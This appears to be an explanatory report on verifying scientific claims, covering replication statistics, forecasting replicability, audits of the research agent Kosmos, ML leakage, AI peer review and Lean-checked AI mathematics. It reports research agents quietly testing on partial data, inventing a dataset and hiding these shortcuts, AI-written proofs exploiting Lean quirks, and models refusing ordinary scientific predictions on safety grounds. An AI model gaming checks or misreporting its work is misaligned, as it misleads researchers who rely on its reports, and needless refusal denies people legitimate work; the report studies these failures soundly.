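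Successful replication can reasonably be defined in several ways. Tyner and colleagues applied 13 criteria to the same set of replications and got rates from 29% to 75%. The table gives the rates for some common criteria, counted per effect for cancer biology and per paper for SCORE.

| Criterion for success | Psychology (2015) | Cancer biology (2021) | SCORE (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect in the same direction | – | 79% | – |
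| Significant effect in the same direction | 36% | 43% | 49% |
| Original effect lies inside the replication's 95% interval | 47% | 18% | 29% |
| Replicators judge that it replicated | 39% | – | 51% |
| Original and replication data, pooled, are significant | – | 62% | 75% |

The first criterion is very lenient, because half of all replications would pass it even if no effect were real. Significance is stricter, but it depends on the size of the replication, so a trivial effect can pass in a huge replication and a real effect can fail in a small one.

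The interval criterion, by contrast, favors small replications. Their intervals are wide and can easily include the original effect, while a large replication has a narrow interval and may count as a failure even when it confirms a real but smaller effect. Even when two unbiased studies of equal size measure the same effect, the first estimate will fall inside the second one's 95% interval only 83% of the time, because both estimates contain random error. If the second study is twice as large, this drops to 74%.

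Pooling the original and replication data gives higher replication rates than testing the replication alone for significance, partly because the original result, which was chosen for being positive, counts towards its own confirmation. Expert judgement added little in SCORE, where analysts' judgements almost always matched statistical significance (correlation 0.98).

Significance in the same direction is the most convenient criterion for comparing projects, since nearly every project reports it. But effect sizes should appear alongside it. In SCORE, the median correlation fell from 0.25 in the original studies to 0.10 in the replications. A correlation of 0.25 accounts for about 6% of the variation in an outcome, and one of 0.10 for about 1%, which may be too little to be worth acting on.

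Researchers can also check a finding by rerunning the original analysis or reanalysing the original data. According to the Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026), SCORE researchers could get the data for only 24% of 600 papers. They tried to reproduce 143 papers and got at least approximately the published result for 74%. For another 100 papers, at least five analysts each reanalysed the same data in their own way, and 74% of the reanalyses reached the original conclusion. These measures were only weakly related to one another and to replicability, so a paper that passes one check may well fail another.

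### What a failed replication shows

A failed replication is good evidence that an effect is smaller than published, but much weaker evidence that there is no effect. Suppose the true correlation is 0.10 and the original paper reported 0.25. A replication with 99.6% power to detect 0.25 has only about 44% power to detect 0.10, so it will probably fail even though the effect is real.

The original result may also have been weak evidence. *How Replicable Are Statistically Significant Findings?* (Vu and Faridani, 2026) estimates that a finding with a p-value of exactly 0.05 would be significant again in 10% to 25% of replications of the same size, depending on the field. These rates are below the 50% expected if the original estimate were exactly right, because findings that only just reach significance have usually benefited from luck (the winner's curse). At a p-value of 0.01, the estimates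 are 23% to 40%. In experimental economics, an 80% chance of replicating requires a p-value below 0.00006.

In Vu and Faridani's model, selective publication can't explain why findings with a given p-value have a low chance of replicating. If journals look only at the p-value, they are as likely to publish a lucky finding as a solid one with the same p-value. Vu and Faridani attribute the low replication rates to small true effects and low statistical power. Their model predicts real replications well without including researchers who manipulate their analyses, but that doesn't establish that manipulation is rare.

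They also calculated how much a replication should change a reader's mind. They call an effect "near null" if a replication of the same size would succeed less than 5% of the time. In experimental economics, a finding with a p-value of 0.05 has a 16% chance of being near null. Such findings as a group replicate 25% of the time, and the near-null ones about 3% of the time. By Bayes' rule:

after a failure: 16% × (97% / 75%) = 21%

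after a success: 16% × (3% / 25%) = 2%

So a successful replication is much more informative than a failed one. The initial odds are far worse for the experiments from *Nature* and *Science*, where a finding that just reaches significance has a 76% chance of being near null. That chance rises to 82% after a failed replication and falls to 21% after a successful one. All these figures are for replications of the same size as the original study, and a failure in a much larger study should count for more.

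A replication can fail for reasons that have nothing to do with statistics, too. Tyner and colleagues give the example of a 2009 study of American political behaviour that used President Obama as a stimulus. Someone repeating it today could use Obama again, the current president or the leader of the participants' own country. The right choice depends on why the effect occurred, which may be exactly what nobody knows. (A success has its own weakness, because both studies may share a faulty measure and so repeat the same mistake.)

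Gilbert, King and colleagues (2016), in *Comment on "Estimating the reproducibility of psychological science"*, made this kind of argument against the 2015 psychology project. They alleged three statistical errors and concluded that its data were consistent with high reproducibility. Their strongest point is that some replications departed from the original methods, and that replications succeeded more often when the original researchers had endorsed the protocol. If the departures caused the failures, the 36% replication rate reflects how the replications were conducted more than how reliable the original findings were.

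Anderson, Bahník and colleagues (2016) objected in *Response to Comment on "Estimating the reproducibility of psychological science"* that Gilbert and colleagues had drawn causal conclusions from selectively interpreted correlations. The correlation has other explanations. Authors who already doubt their finding may be reluctant to endorse an attempt to repeat it, and the group without endorsement included authors who had never answered. Anderson and colleagues thought the data did not yet justify optimism or pessimism.

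Ten years later, the case for pessimism is stronger. SCORE used large samples and plans reviewed in advance, but its replication rate was still 49%. The rate was about the same whether the team collected new data (48%) or used an existing dataset that the original researchers hadn't used (51%), so poorly run replication experiments are unlikely to be the main cause of the failures. Many of the failed findings may be true only in their original setting, but findings that narrow are not much use to anyone who wants to build on them.

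### How well people and machines forecast replication

Replications are slow and expensive, so it would help to predict which findings are likely to fail. SCORE tried two ways of asking people for these predictions. In a prediction market, participants trade contracts that pay out if a finding replicates, and the price serves as the forecast. In the other, small groups discuss a paper and the organisers combine their estimates.

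*Large-scale human predictions of the replicability of published social and behavioural science* describes forecasts for 3,000 papers from prediction markets and discussion groups, and compares them with the results of 37 replications. The markets were right 73% of the time and the discussion groups 68%. Both had an AUC of 0.76, meaning that a randomly chosen finding that replicated had a higher forecast than a randomly chosen one that didn't 76% of the time. The Center for Open Science's announcement gives success rates of 76% and 78%, but these come from whichever scoring method was most favourable. With only 37 replications, the markets' true accuracy could be anywhere from 57% to 85%, and the sample is too small to show whether either method is more accurate.

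The p-value may already contain much of what forecasters know about whether a finding will replicate. Vu and Faridani compared prediction markets on 70 studies with their own model, which uses only the test statistics and costs almost nothing to run. They used the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 for a successful replication, 0 for a failure). Lower scores are better, and always forecasting 50% gives 0.25. The model scored 0.216 and the markets 0.220. The markets did better on the *Nature* and *Science* experiments and worse in economics, so the overall result is best read as a tie.

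Automated forecasts that read more of the paper have had mixed results. SCORE's three AI systems, described in *Innovations in machine assessment of replicability*, failed to separate the claims that replicated from those that didn't. The Center for Open Science then ran a public competition in three rounds:

| Round | Claims | Teams that beat a Brier score of 0.25 | Top-rated fifth that replicated | Bottom-rated fifth that replicated |
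|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 132 | 0 of 10 | 4 points more than the bottom fifth | – |
| 2 | 130 | 15 of 15 | 78% | 33% |
| 3 | 41 | 8 of 15 | 61% | 29% |

Before round 2, the teams received the outcomes of round 1, which came from the same programme. The claims in round 3 came from a different project, on health behaviour. Only 46% replicated, and the most confident forecasts were much too confident. The systems therefore seem to have learned something real, but also something particular to SCORE. The Center for Open Science wants scores consistently below 0.20 before it regards automated forecasting as a workable way to assess research.

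Combining people with software may slightly improve forecasts of which findings will replicate. In *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability*, Chakravorti, Fraleigh and colleagues (2026) trained trading programs on 402 earlier replications and let people trade alongside them on 30 new claims. The mixed markets mostly matched or beat the markets with programs alone, except in marketing and education. The programs alone were a weak baseline because, according to a review on PREreview, they forecast success for all 30 claims.

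Saynova, Hansson and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying Non-Replicable Social Science Studies with Language Models*, had language models play the participants in 14 behavioural studies to see whether the simulated answers supported the original findings. The best model had an F1 score of 77%, which combines the share of target cases a method finds with the share of its flags that are correct. But nine of the 14 studies had replicated, and if those are the target cases, calling every study replicable would score 78%. The models are also old, so the result is weak evidence either way about current ones.

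Being in the top-rated fifth in round 3 multiplied the odds of replication by about 1.8, and being in the bottom fifth roughly halved them. The imaginary laboratory test in the previous section had a likelihood ratio of 16, so a forecast is a poor substitute for a test, but it can help decide what to test. A laboratory that repeated 20 findings would expect about 12 to hold if they came from the top fifth, and about six if they came from the bottom fifth. The top fifth suits someone looking for a finding to build on, while the bottom fifth suits someone who has already built on one and wants to catch a mistake early. Holzmeister, Johannesson and colleagues tested this use directly in *Examining the replicability of online experiments selected by a decision market*, letting a market select the studies to repeat.

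### Systems trained on the published record

Language models learn much of their science from papers like these. In a sample of 200 papers, Tyner and colleagues estimated that 90% of all claims, not just the headline ones, had significant results. Training text of this kind contains about nine positive results for every one that isn't, and most of them have no replication to check them against.

How often published findings replicate also affects how to interpret evidence that models predict results well. Neuroscience News' *AI Outperforms Experts in Predicting Study Outcomes* describes a test in which language models and neuroscientists tried to tell real abstracts from fabricated ones. The models were right 81% of the time and the neuroscientists 63%. But the test counted the published abstract as correct, so if a published result was a fluke, a model got credit for choosing it and would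 have lost the point for correctly rejecting it.

A hypothesis that a model assembles from several papers can be less likely to hold than any of the findings it depends on. Suppose it needs three published findings to hold, each with an independent 50% chance of replicating. The chance that all three replicate is 12.5%, and even then the hypothesis might not follow from them. If each finding had an 80% chance, the chance that all three replicate would be 51%. Someone who receives such a proposal can start by listing the findings it depends on and looking up their p-values and any replications, which takes far less work than an experiment.

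## Checking the data, the analysis and the novelty before any experiment

Looking up the findings that a proposal depends on is one of several checks that need only a computer and some time. The others are restating the claim so that it could be proved wrong, rerunning the analysis, looking for leakage, comparing the result with a simple baseline and with chance, and searching for earlier reports. It makes sense to do them in this order because a problem at one step can make the later steps pointless. For example, if a correlation came from mixed-up samples, comparing it with chance is no use.

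| Check | How a failure shows itself |
|---|---|
| Restate the claim | Nobody can name a result that would count against it |
| Rerun the analysis | The number changes, or the code used different data from those described |
| Look for leakage | Accuracy drops on new patients, later dates or another hospital |
| Compare with a simple baseline | An old or trivial method does as well |
| Compare with a null model | Random inputs often do as well |
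| Search for earlier reports | The same relation turns up under another name |

Some of the best evidence on these checks comes from Kosmos, a research agent that Edison Scientific released in November 2025. A user gives Kosmos a dataset and a broad objective, and it spends up to 12 hours analysing the data, reading papers and writing reports. According to the developers' technical report, *Kosmos* (Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues, 2025), an average run includes 166 data analyses and draws on 1,500 papers.

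### Restating the claim and rerunning the analysis

Kosmos proposed from one dataset that a cell's "baseline DNA damage response capacity" predicts how strongly radiation activates the genes controlled by p53, a protein that stops damaged cells from dividing. This claim is hard to refute as worded, because "capacity" could mean many things. *When AI Does Science* (Nusrat and Nusrat, 2025) defined capacity as the average activity of five genes that Kosmos had named, measured before irradiation, and the response as the average rise in nine genes controlled by p53 six hours after irradiation. If the claim is true, the two averages should be correlated across cell lines, and a correlation near zero would count against it.

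These choices are best settled before looking at the result, since a different set of genes or a later time point might give a more flattering answer. A restatement is precise enough if two people working from it separately would calculate the same number. Agents' own metrics often need to be restated this precisely. Mitchener and colleagues report that Kosmos tends to invent unorthodox metrics that are statistically sound but hard to interpret.

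The person who reruns the analysis should ideally start from the raw data without looking at the agent's code, because running the same code again will reproduce its bugs. Edison Scientific's evaluators worked this way. One Kosmos report included a very strong negative correlation between a type of membrane fat and the molecule carnosine in the brains of one group of mice. An evaluator found that the agent had apparently mixed up the values for some of the mice. With the right values, the correlation was weak (p-value of about 0.3).

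Reading the code is still worthwhile afterwards, because it can reveal what the paper leaves out. In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) gave two research agents an invented puzzle and secretly flipped 20% or 30% of the test answers. With 30% flipped, even a perfect method should score only about 70%. In one run, an agent reported 71%, and its code showed that it had tested on only part of the data. In another, an agent had made up its own dataset to save time. The papers produced in these runs didn't disclose either shortcut.

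Luo and colleagues also found that both agents chose which experiments to report partly by their scores on the test data, which should play no part in that choice. To show this, they took five finished experiments and reversed the test scores, so that the best experiment had the worst score. The agents still favoured experiments with high test scores, even when the other results were weak.

The number of analyses also matters. If each of the 166 analyses in an average Kosmos run tested one false hypothesis at the 5% level, about eight would come out significant by chance. Users may also see the best of several runs. Rodriques and Hinks (2025) mention in the company's announcement, *Kosmos*, that they often run the system several times on the same objective. Anyone judging a proposal should therefore ask for the logs as well as the paper. When Luo and colleagues had a language model look for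 these methodological faults, it was right 51% of the time from the paper alone, no better than chance, and 74% with the logs and code.

### Looking for leakage

Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, distinguish eight forms of leakage:

| Form | Example |
|---|---|
| No separate test set | Researchers measure accuracy on the patients the model learned from |
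| Joint preparation of the data | They fill in missing values using averages that include the test patients |
| Joint selection of inputs | They pick the 20 most predictive genes using all patients, then test on some of them |
| Duplicates | The same record is in both the training and the test data |
| An illegitimate input | A model predicts high blood pressure from data that include blood pressure drugs |
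| Leakage from the future | The model trains on 2020 and is tested on 2015 |
| Related samples | Tissue images from one patient are in both sets |
| A biased test set | A study of autism diagnosis leaves out the borderline cases |

The last three forms are easy to miss because the training and test data can be separate and the test still be easier than the task in the claim. If the claim is about new patients, every image from a given patient has to go on the same side of the split. The same applies to families of related proteins.

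As of May 2024, Princeton University's web page *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, which Kapoor and Narayanan maintain, listed 41 publications that had found leakage in 30 fields, affecting 648 papers. That is up from 294 papers in 17 fields in their 2023 article. Kapoor and Narayanan regard such counts as a lower bound, partly because most reviewers read only the papers, not the code.

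The count isn't a base rate, because publications that found no leakage would not be on the list. In the reviews of more than 50 papers, the share of papers affected ranged from 15% in neuroimaging (18 of 122) to 91% in law (156 of 171). Prominent papers can have leakage too. AI Snake Oil's *Introducing the REFORMS checklist for ML-based science* mentions a 2020 cancer paper in *Nature* that had more than 600 citations before anyone found the leakage.

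For their own case study, on predicting civil wars, Kapoor and Narayanan found 12 papers with complete code and data. Four of these reported that complex machine-learning models beat logistic regression, a simple, decades-old statistical method. All four had leakage that nobody could have found by reading the papers. One had filled in missing values using the training and test data together, and another used inputs that were stand-ins for the outcome. After Kapoor and Narayanan corrected the errors, the advantage disappeared in three papers and shrank from 0.14 to 0.01 (in AUC) in the fourth.

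One proposed form has 21 questions that require researchers to argue why each kind of leakage is absent from their own model. A group of 19 researchers followed in 2024 with a broader checklist of 32 recommended practices (Lyon, 2024). Answers on a form like this can be false, and outsiders can check them only if the code and data are available.

These methods require knowing what the model was trained on, and outsiders usually don't know that about a commercial language model. One option is to edit the data and see whether the answer changes, as Zhang and Li did with PECAM1. Another is to test the model on results that did not exist when its training ended. *Science Prediction Universe* (2026), a collection of experiments in chemistry, materials science, biology and medicine, hides each outcome until the model's prediction is final.

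### Simple baselines and null models

The civil war papers also show why a baseline is useful. A large improvement over a simple method is a reason to look harder for leakage, and no improvement means the complicated model has added little. The comparison also needs an error margin. In one of the other civil war papers, the test data contained only 11 outbreaks of war, so the reported AUC of 0.85 was compatible with anything from 0.66 to 0.95, and the model's advantage over the others could easily have been luck.

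For a claim about a pattern in data, the equivalent is a null model, which simulates the results that chance alone would give. Nusrat and Nusrat used null models to audit three hypotheses from Kosmos. Besides the one about p53, Kosmos had proposed that the activity of two genes, OGT and CDO1, predicts how groups of other genes respond to radiation in breast cancer cells. It had also proposed a 12-gene "signature", an average of 12 genes' activity that would predict how soon prostate cancer returns after radiotherapy and hormone treatment. For each claim, Nusrat and Nusrat repeated the calculation with thousands of randomly chosen genes or sets of genes:

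| Claim | Sample | Result | Random choices that did at least as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five DNA damage genes predict the p53 response | 4 cell lines | Correlation −0.40 | 75.6% |
| OGT predicts how far one group of genes is turned down | 16 cell lines | Correlation 0.23 | 34.1% |
| CDO1 predicts how far another group is turned up | 16 cell lines | Correlation 0.70 | 0.39% |
| The signature puts patients in the right order | 248 patients | Concordance 0.613 | 1.7% |
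| The signature has a large effect on risk | 248 patients | Hazard ratio 2.46 | 37.4% |

The last column is the empirical p-value, so the p53 claim has p = 0.756 and CDO1 has p = 0.0039.

Nusrat and Nusrat seem to go too far in calling the p53 claim refuted. There are 24 ways to rank four cell lines, and 18 of them (75%) give a correlation of at least 0.40 in either direction, which is almost exactly the share found with random genes. Even a perfect correlation in either direction would arise by chance in two of the 24 rankings, or 8% of the time, so an ordinary rank test on four cell lines could not have reached the 5% level. The data were too few to provide much evidence for or against the link, and Kosmos's mistake was to present it as a discovery.

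CDO1 is the audit's clear success, but the null model may have been too lenient. Comparing CDO1 with random genes is fair if Kosmos chose it for reasons unrelated to these data, and Nusrat and Nusrat think the literature may have guided the choice. But if Kosmos searched the dataset for genes with strong correlations, it was bound to find one, since 0.39% of 20,000 genes is 78 genes. A stricter null model would shuffle the responses among the cell lines, repeat the whole search on each shuffled dataset and record the best correlation each time. CDO1's correlation would then have to be stronger than those. The audit also tested only a correlation, whereas Kosmos had proposed that the two genes regulate the response.

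The signature's effect on risk was significant in an ordinary test (p = 0.007), but more than a third of random signatures had an effect at least as large. Nusrat and Nusrat suggest that this is because the activity of many genes varies with how fast cells divide, and fast-dividing tumours return sooner. They classed the signature as ambiguous because it did well on concordance, the share of pairs of patients that a score puts in the right order (guessing gives 0.5). Concordance is probably the better guide here, because the hazard ratio is the change in risk per unit of gene activity and can be very large for a random signature that barely varies between patients.

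The audit covered only four claims. Nusrat and Nusrat's summary lists one success, one failure and one ambiguous result, but leaves out the fourth claim, OGT. One well-supported claim out of four is compatible with a true rate of about 5% to 70%. Nusrat and Nusrat also used the same datasets as Kosmos, so the audit could expose weak claims but could not provide new evidence for the well-supported one. Their null models treat genes as interchangeable, although genes in the same pathway tend to vary together.

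### What the developers' 79.4% measures

Edison Scientific's own figure for Kosmos is much higher. Mitchener and colleagues took 102 statements from three reports and asked scientists to judge each one without seeing the code or papers behind it. They judged 79.4% of the statements accurate, but the rate depended on the type of statement. (The counts below are the ones that fit the published percentages.)

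| Type of statement | What the evaluator did | Judged accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Data analysis | Repeated the analysis on the same data | 85.5% (47 of 55) |
| Literature | Looked for support in published papers | 82.1% (23 of 28) |
| Interpretation | Judged whether it followed from the results, taking those as correct | 57.9% (11 of 19) |

Rodriques and Hinks describe the 79.4% as the share of Kosmos's "conclusions" that are accurate. Most readers would take a conclusion to be an interpretation, and 58% of interpretations were accurate (interval 36% to 77%). That rate may be too high, because an interpretation of a wrong result could still be rated accurate.

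None of these percentages is a survival rate for discoveries. Repeating an analysis on the same data is the lowest level of validation, and a false discovery can consist entirely of accurate statements. For instance, the correlation of −0.40 does appear in the p53 data. Accurate statements can also be unimportant. Mitchener and colleagues think Kosmos did badly on interpretation because it tends to confuse statistical significance with scientific value.

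A discovery also depends on several statements being accurate at once. Each discovery in a Kosmos report contains about 25 claims. If a discovery needs only five of them, four analyses and one interpretation, and errors are independent, the chance that all five are accurate is 0.855⁴ × 0.579, or about 31%. Errors probably cluster, which would make the chance higher, but 79.4% is still a poor estimate for the whole discovery.

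To measure a survival rate, someone would have to take every discovery from a set of runs and test them all on new data. Mitchener and colleagues instead present seven discoveries as examples. Some of these did face new data. Kosmos had proposed that in ageing mice, neurons in a brain region vulnerable to Alzheimer's disease lose activity in a family of genes called flippases. The same decline appeared in another group's mouse data, though it was smaller. This is good evidence for that discovery, but a handful of chosen examples can't give a rate. (Laboratory tests of agents' hypotheses have a section of their own.)

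### Searching for earlier reports

Three of the seven discoveries reproduced findings that people had already made, which the developers intended as a test. For one of these, about how neurons connect in different species, Rodriques and Hinks disclose that a paper with the same result was public before the training of Kosmos's language models ended. Kosmos didn't open the paper during the run, but the models may have learned the result earlier. An agent's log of what it read is therefore not enough to establish that a finding is new, and someone has to search the literature separately. A reasonable procedure is:

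1. Reduce the claim to a bare relation, such as "more of X goes with less of Y in Z", and list other names for each part. These include old gene names, code names for drugs and the terms used in neighbouring fields. Kapoor and Narayanan had trouble searching for leakage because different fields had different words for the same errors.

2. Search for the relation in other species, tissues and diseases. Kosmos proposed that high blood levels of a protein called SOD2 may reduce scarring of the human heart. Researchers had already documented SOD2's role in mice, so the new part is the evidence in humans.

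3. Start from the dataset and find every paper that has used it, including the supplementary tables. The people who collected the data may have reported the finding in passing. Then follow the citations to and from the papers that the agent cited, and look through patents, theses and preprints.

4. Ask whether the result is a familiar pattern in disguise. For the prostate signature, this would mean adding a standard measure of cell division to the model and checking whether the 12 genes still improve the prediction.

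5. Write down the databases, search terms and date, and report the outcome as "no earlier report found" rather than "new".

For a molecule or a crystal, the searcher should search by structure, because the same substance can have many names. The searcher should expect to find earlier work, like the experts described earlier who presumed plagiarism. The section on materials covers disputes over whether predicted materials were new.

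An earlier report of the same relation counts only against a claim's novelty. If an independent team found the relation in different data, the claim is more likely to be true.

### Whether other models can do the checking

These checks take expert time, which could be saved by giving the work to another model. *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science* (Bao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) is the largest test of models as judges of hypotheses. In it, 26 language models proposed hypotheses based on the background and central question of recent preprints in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science. Each preprint's author then rated five of these hypotheses for novelty, feasibility and probability of being true. Of about 112,000 scientists invited, 6,749 took part and 5,259 gave usable ratings.

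Bao and colleagues asked three models to rate the same hypotheses. The correlation with the scientists' ratings did not exceed 0.35 on any measure. The models scored nearly everything slightly above the middle of the scale, and encouraging them to use extreme scores barely helped. Standard novelty formulas, such as those measuring how much the wording differs from the background text, were close to chance at predicting which of two ideas a scientist would find more novel.

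This is weak, but it's unclear how much better any judge could do. If ratings follow a bell curve, two judges whose ratings correlate at 0.35 agree on which of two ideas is better about 61% of the time. Bao and colleagues found that human reviewers of conference papers also agree with each other 61% of the time. When the team showed the models two hypotheses side by side instead of asking for separate scores, the models agreed with the scientist in 53% to 61% of cases, though rewording the question could change the answer. A small model they trained on the scientists' ratings did better, reaching 69% for novelty and 67% for probability in biology.

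Nobody tested the hypotheses, so the study measures agreement with expert opinion, not whether the hypotheses are true. Some of those opinions will be wrong, and the scientists gave higher probabilities to ideas that resembled their own. A model could therefore disagree with the experts and be right, and a model trained to match them would learn their preferences along with their knowledge.

Bao and colleagues also counted null hypotheses, which state that there is no effect or no relationship. Scientists seldom propose them, and every model proposed them even less often. Someone who asks a model for alternative explanations should therefore add the null hypothesis to the list.

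The models in that study date from 2025 or earlier, and stronger ones do better at the related task of criticising papers. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026), 45 scientists assessed 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. They judged 60% of GPT-5.2's criticisms to be correct, significant and backed by evidence, compared with 48% for the best human reviewer of each paper. Part of this gap may exist because the models could make at most five points per paper, while the human reviews averaged about nine. The models made more incorrect criticisms than the best human reviewer, typically because they lacked knowledge of a subfield's conventions or lost track of long supplementary files.

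Two AI reviewers raised the same issue more often than two human reviewers did (21% against 3%), so a second model is less of an independent check than a second person. Using several models still helps. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best system, GPT-5.5, caught 71, and all the systems together caught 93. The seven they all missed were deletions. In one paper, Litvak had removed the statements that the study was preregistered and that it reported every measure, and no system flagged either omission. A person using a model as a reviewer should therefore ask separately what the paper ought to contain but doesn't.

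Litvak measured what share of errors the systems caught but not their false-positive rate. GPT-5.5 made 512 comments and caught 71 errors. The papers also had flaws of their own, so nobody knows how many of the other comments were correct. For now, it makes sense to have a person check a model's criticisms before accepting them. It is also unclear how strongly a lack of serious criticism supports a paper.

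Models could also help by predicting how an experiment will turn out. *SciPredict* (2026) tested this in the natural sciences and found that experts were right only about 20% of the time, with some models doing slightly better. But the experts were right about 80% of the time on questions they considered predictable and 5% on those they thought needed an experiment, while the models' confidence was a poor guide to their accuracy. In *Science Prediction Universe*, two of the newest models, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1, ended most of their runs by refusing on safety grounds, mainly in chemistry, biology and medicine. Anyone who plans to use such a model as a checker in those fields should first make sure that it will answer.

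## Mathematical results that a proof checker can verify

Mathematical proofs are easier to check than data analyses or hypotheses, because a small program can verify every step of a proof written in a language such as Lean. People still have to check that the computer proved the right theorem, which can be easy or very hard.

### How Lean checks a proof

Lean, which Leo de Moura introduced in 2013 while at Microsoft, is the proof assistant that most mathematicians use. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, describes its library, Mathlib, which holds nearly 300,000 theorems and over 100,000 definitions. A new proof can cite any of these instead of starting from nothing. The check works like this:

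1. Somebody writes the statement of the theorem in Lean, using definitions from Mathlib or new ones.
2. A person or a model writes a proof. It can include shortcuts such as "simplify this expression", and its author can find it by any method, including guesswork.
3. Lean expands the proof into a "proof term", which spells out every elementary step.
4. A small program called the kernel compares each step with a fixed set of logical rules. For example, if one part of the term proves "if A then B" and another part proves A, the two together prove B. The kernel makes sure that the two A's match, and rejects the proof if they don't.

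Only the kernel has to be trusted to check the logic. Freer and Subramanian (2026), in their MIT lecture notes *Lean*, say this design is why Lean suits AI. If a model cheats in step 2, or Lean has a bug in step 3, the result is a bad proof term, which the kernel will reject.

The kernel can have bugs, and Lean has had at least one that could have let a false statement through. But de Moura (2026) notes in *Lean* that people can export proofs and check them independently. One option is nanoda, a second kernel written in a different programming language. A false theorem would then have to get past both kernels.

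Until recently the main obstacle was the labour of writing proofs in this form. Hales gives the example of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, whose formal proof took about 20 work-years and 500,000 lines. In September 2026 Anthropic announced a 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that its system had generated in 11 days. *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) explains how any mathematician with a subscription to a leading model can formalise their own papers.

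### Whether the computer proved the right theorem

The kernel can't check whether the formal statement means the same as the sentence in the paper. *Auto-formalization of mathematics with Lean*, a university lecture, identifies the translation into formal language as the main danger, because a valid check can "certify the wrong theorem".

Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, shows how someone could misstate Fermat's Last Theorem. The obvious way to write it is that for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, with n at least 3, aⁿ + bⁿ is not equal to cⁿ. This statement is false in Lean, where the natural numbers include 0, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

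That mistake is fairly harmless because nobody could prove the false statement, and the failure would alert them. A mistake that makes the theorem too easy is more dangerous. For example, someone might try to exclude zero by requiring a, b and c to be greater than 0, but type "less than 0". No natural number is less than 0, so the theorem covers no cases and is trivially true, and Lean would accept a very short proof of it. A good precaution is to ask a model to prove that the assumptions contradict each other, because such a proof would show that the theorem covers no cases.

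How much a person has to read to check a formal statement depends on the definitions it uses. One of OpenAI's October results is that the Riemann zeta function, which governs how the prime numbers are spread out, has no zeros with real part above 7/8. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that the formal statement is nine lines long and uses Mathlib's own definition of the function. Someone outside OpenAI has also replicated the check, which leaves little doubt about the result.

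The classification of finite simple groups is much harder to read. This theorem lists all the basic building blocks of finite groups, the algebraic structures that describe symmetry. *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, by Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, presents a complete formal proof of 43 million lines. To understand just the statement, a reader needs about 5,600 lines of definitions, most of which an AI system wrote. In November, Xena knew of nobody who claimed to have checked the definitions of the 26 "sporadic" groups, which fit no pattern.

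Xena considers the existence of the proof the best evidence that the statement is right. This makes sense for one kind of error, because if a wrong definition had left a group off the list, the theorem would be false and have no proof. But a definition that was too broad would make the theorem easier to prove, and a successful proof wouldn't reveal the mistake.

A proof can also depend on added assumptions, because Lean lets an author declare any statement to be an axiom. This is sometimes a reasonable way to use an earlier result that is too hard to formalise. Rute (2025), in a discussion among Lean users, estimated that every added axiom makes a proof twice as hard to trust. Rute also warned of AI-written proofs that exploit quirks of Lean or put contradictory assumptions before the theorem, though these had been rare.

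Comparator, a tool listed in the Lean package index Reservoir, takes one file containing the statement and another containing the proof. It checks that the proof establishes exactly that statement and uses only the permitted axioms, typically Lean's three standard ones. If a person who understands the subject writes the statement file, the model cannot change the question, but that person still has to state it correctly.

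### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

The largest test so far of machine-written mathematics is the collection of 722 papers that OpenAI posted on 6 October 2026, with results on 372 of about 4,000 problems. Leech and colleagues give OpenAI's breakdown as 63% full solutions and another 27% solutions of special cases:

| Outcome, by OpenAI's count | Problems | Share of those attempted |
|---|---|---|
| Any result | 372 | 9% |
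| Full solution | about 234 | 6% |
| Special cases only | about 100 | 2.5% |

These yields are per proposal, and most of the results had not faced an outside check when OpenAI posted them. OpenAI put the average computing effort at about three hours of ChatGPT Pro, which Leech and colleagues convert, very roughly, to between $100 and $1,000 per result. The zeta paper, which took more than the standard procedure, is 199 pages long. Paying an expert to spend two weeks reading it would cost far more than producing the average result did.

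About 45% of the papers came with Lean code, but the code doesn't always cover the main result. Xena counted 290 theorems with code, and in around 38 of them (13%) the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper proves Lech's conjecture, a problem in algebra that had been open since 1960, but its Lean code covers only a corollary. OpenAI had never claimed otherwise, and Xena's impression is that it posted some formalisations before they were finished. If the 13% applies to papers as well as theorems, Lean code covers the main result of about 39% of the 722 papers.

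On 7 October OpenAI withdrew three papers, none of which had Lean code. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), a sign error had invalidated an argument in one paper and a construction that the other two depended on.

| | Papers with Lean code | Papers without |
|---|---|---|
| Number | about 325 | about 397 |
| Withdrawn by 12 November | 0 | 3 (0.8%) |
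| Survival rate | 100% where the code proves the main theorem | unknown |

The 100% figure holds only if the formal statements are faithful. Xena recommends four tests for any AI-written Lean code, beginning with whether the statement matches the paper and whether the code compiles. As of mid-November, nobody had run these tests systematically on the release, although Xena had no reason to expect failures. Compiling can be difficult for outsiders. Kevin Buzzard, the mathematician who runs Xena, ran out of memory compiling Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem and succeeded only after Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

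The withdrawals are weak evidence about the value of Lean. All three came from one error, and a single error in a randomly chosen paper would have had a 55% chance of being in the group without code. The formal proofs are trustworthy because of how the kernel works.

### Why three withdrawals is a lower bound

A survival rate requires the number of papers tested, and nobody has recorded how many of the 397 unformalised papers anyone read carefully. The 0.8% is therefore not an error rate, and it does not show that the other 99.2% are correct. If mathematicians had checked 40 of the papers by the time of the withdrawals and found one with an error of its own, the rate would be 2.5%, and we would expect about ten such papers among the 397, plus any that depend on them.

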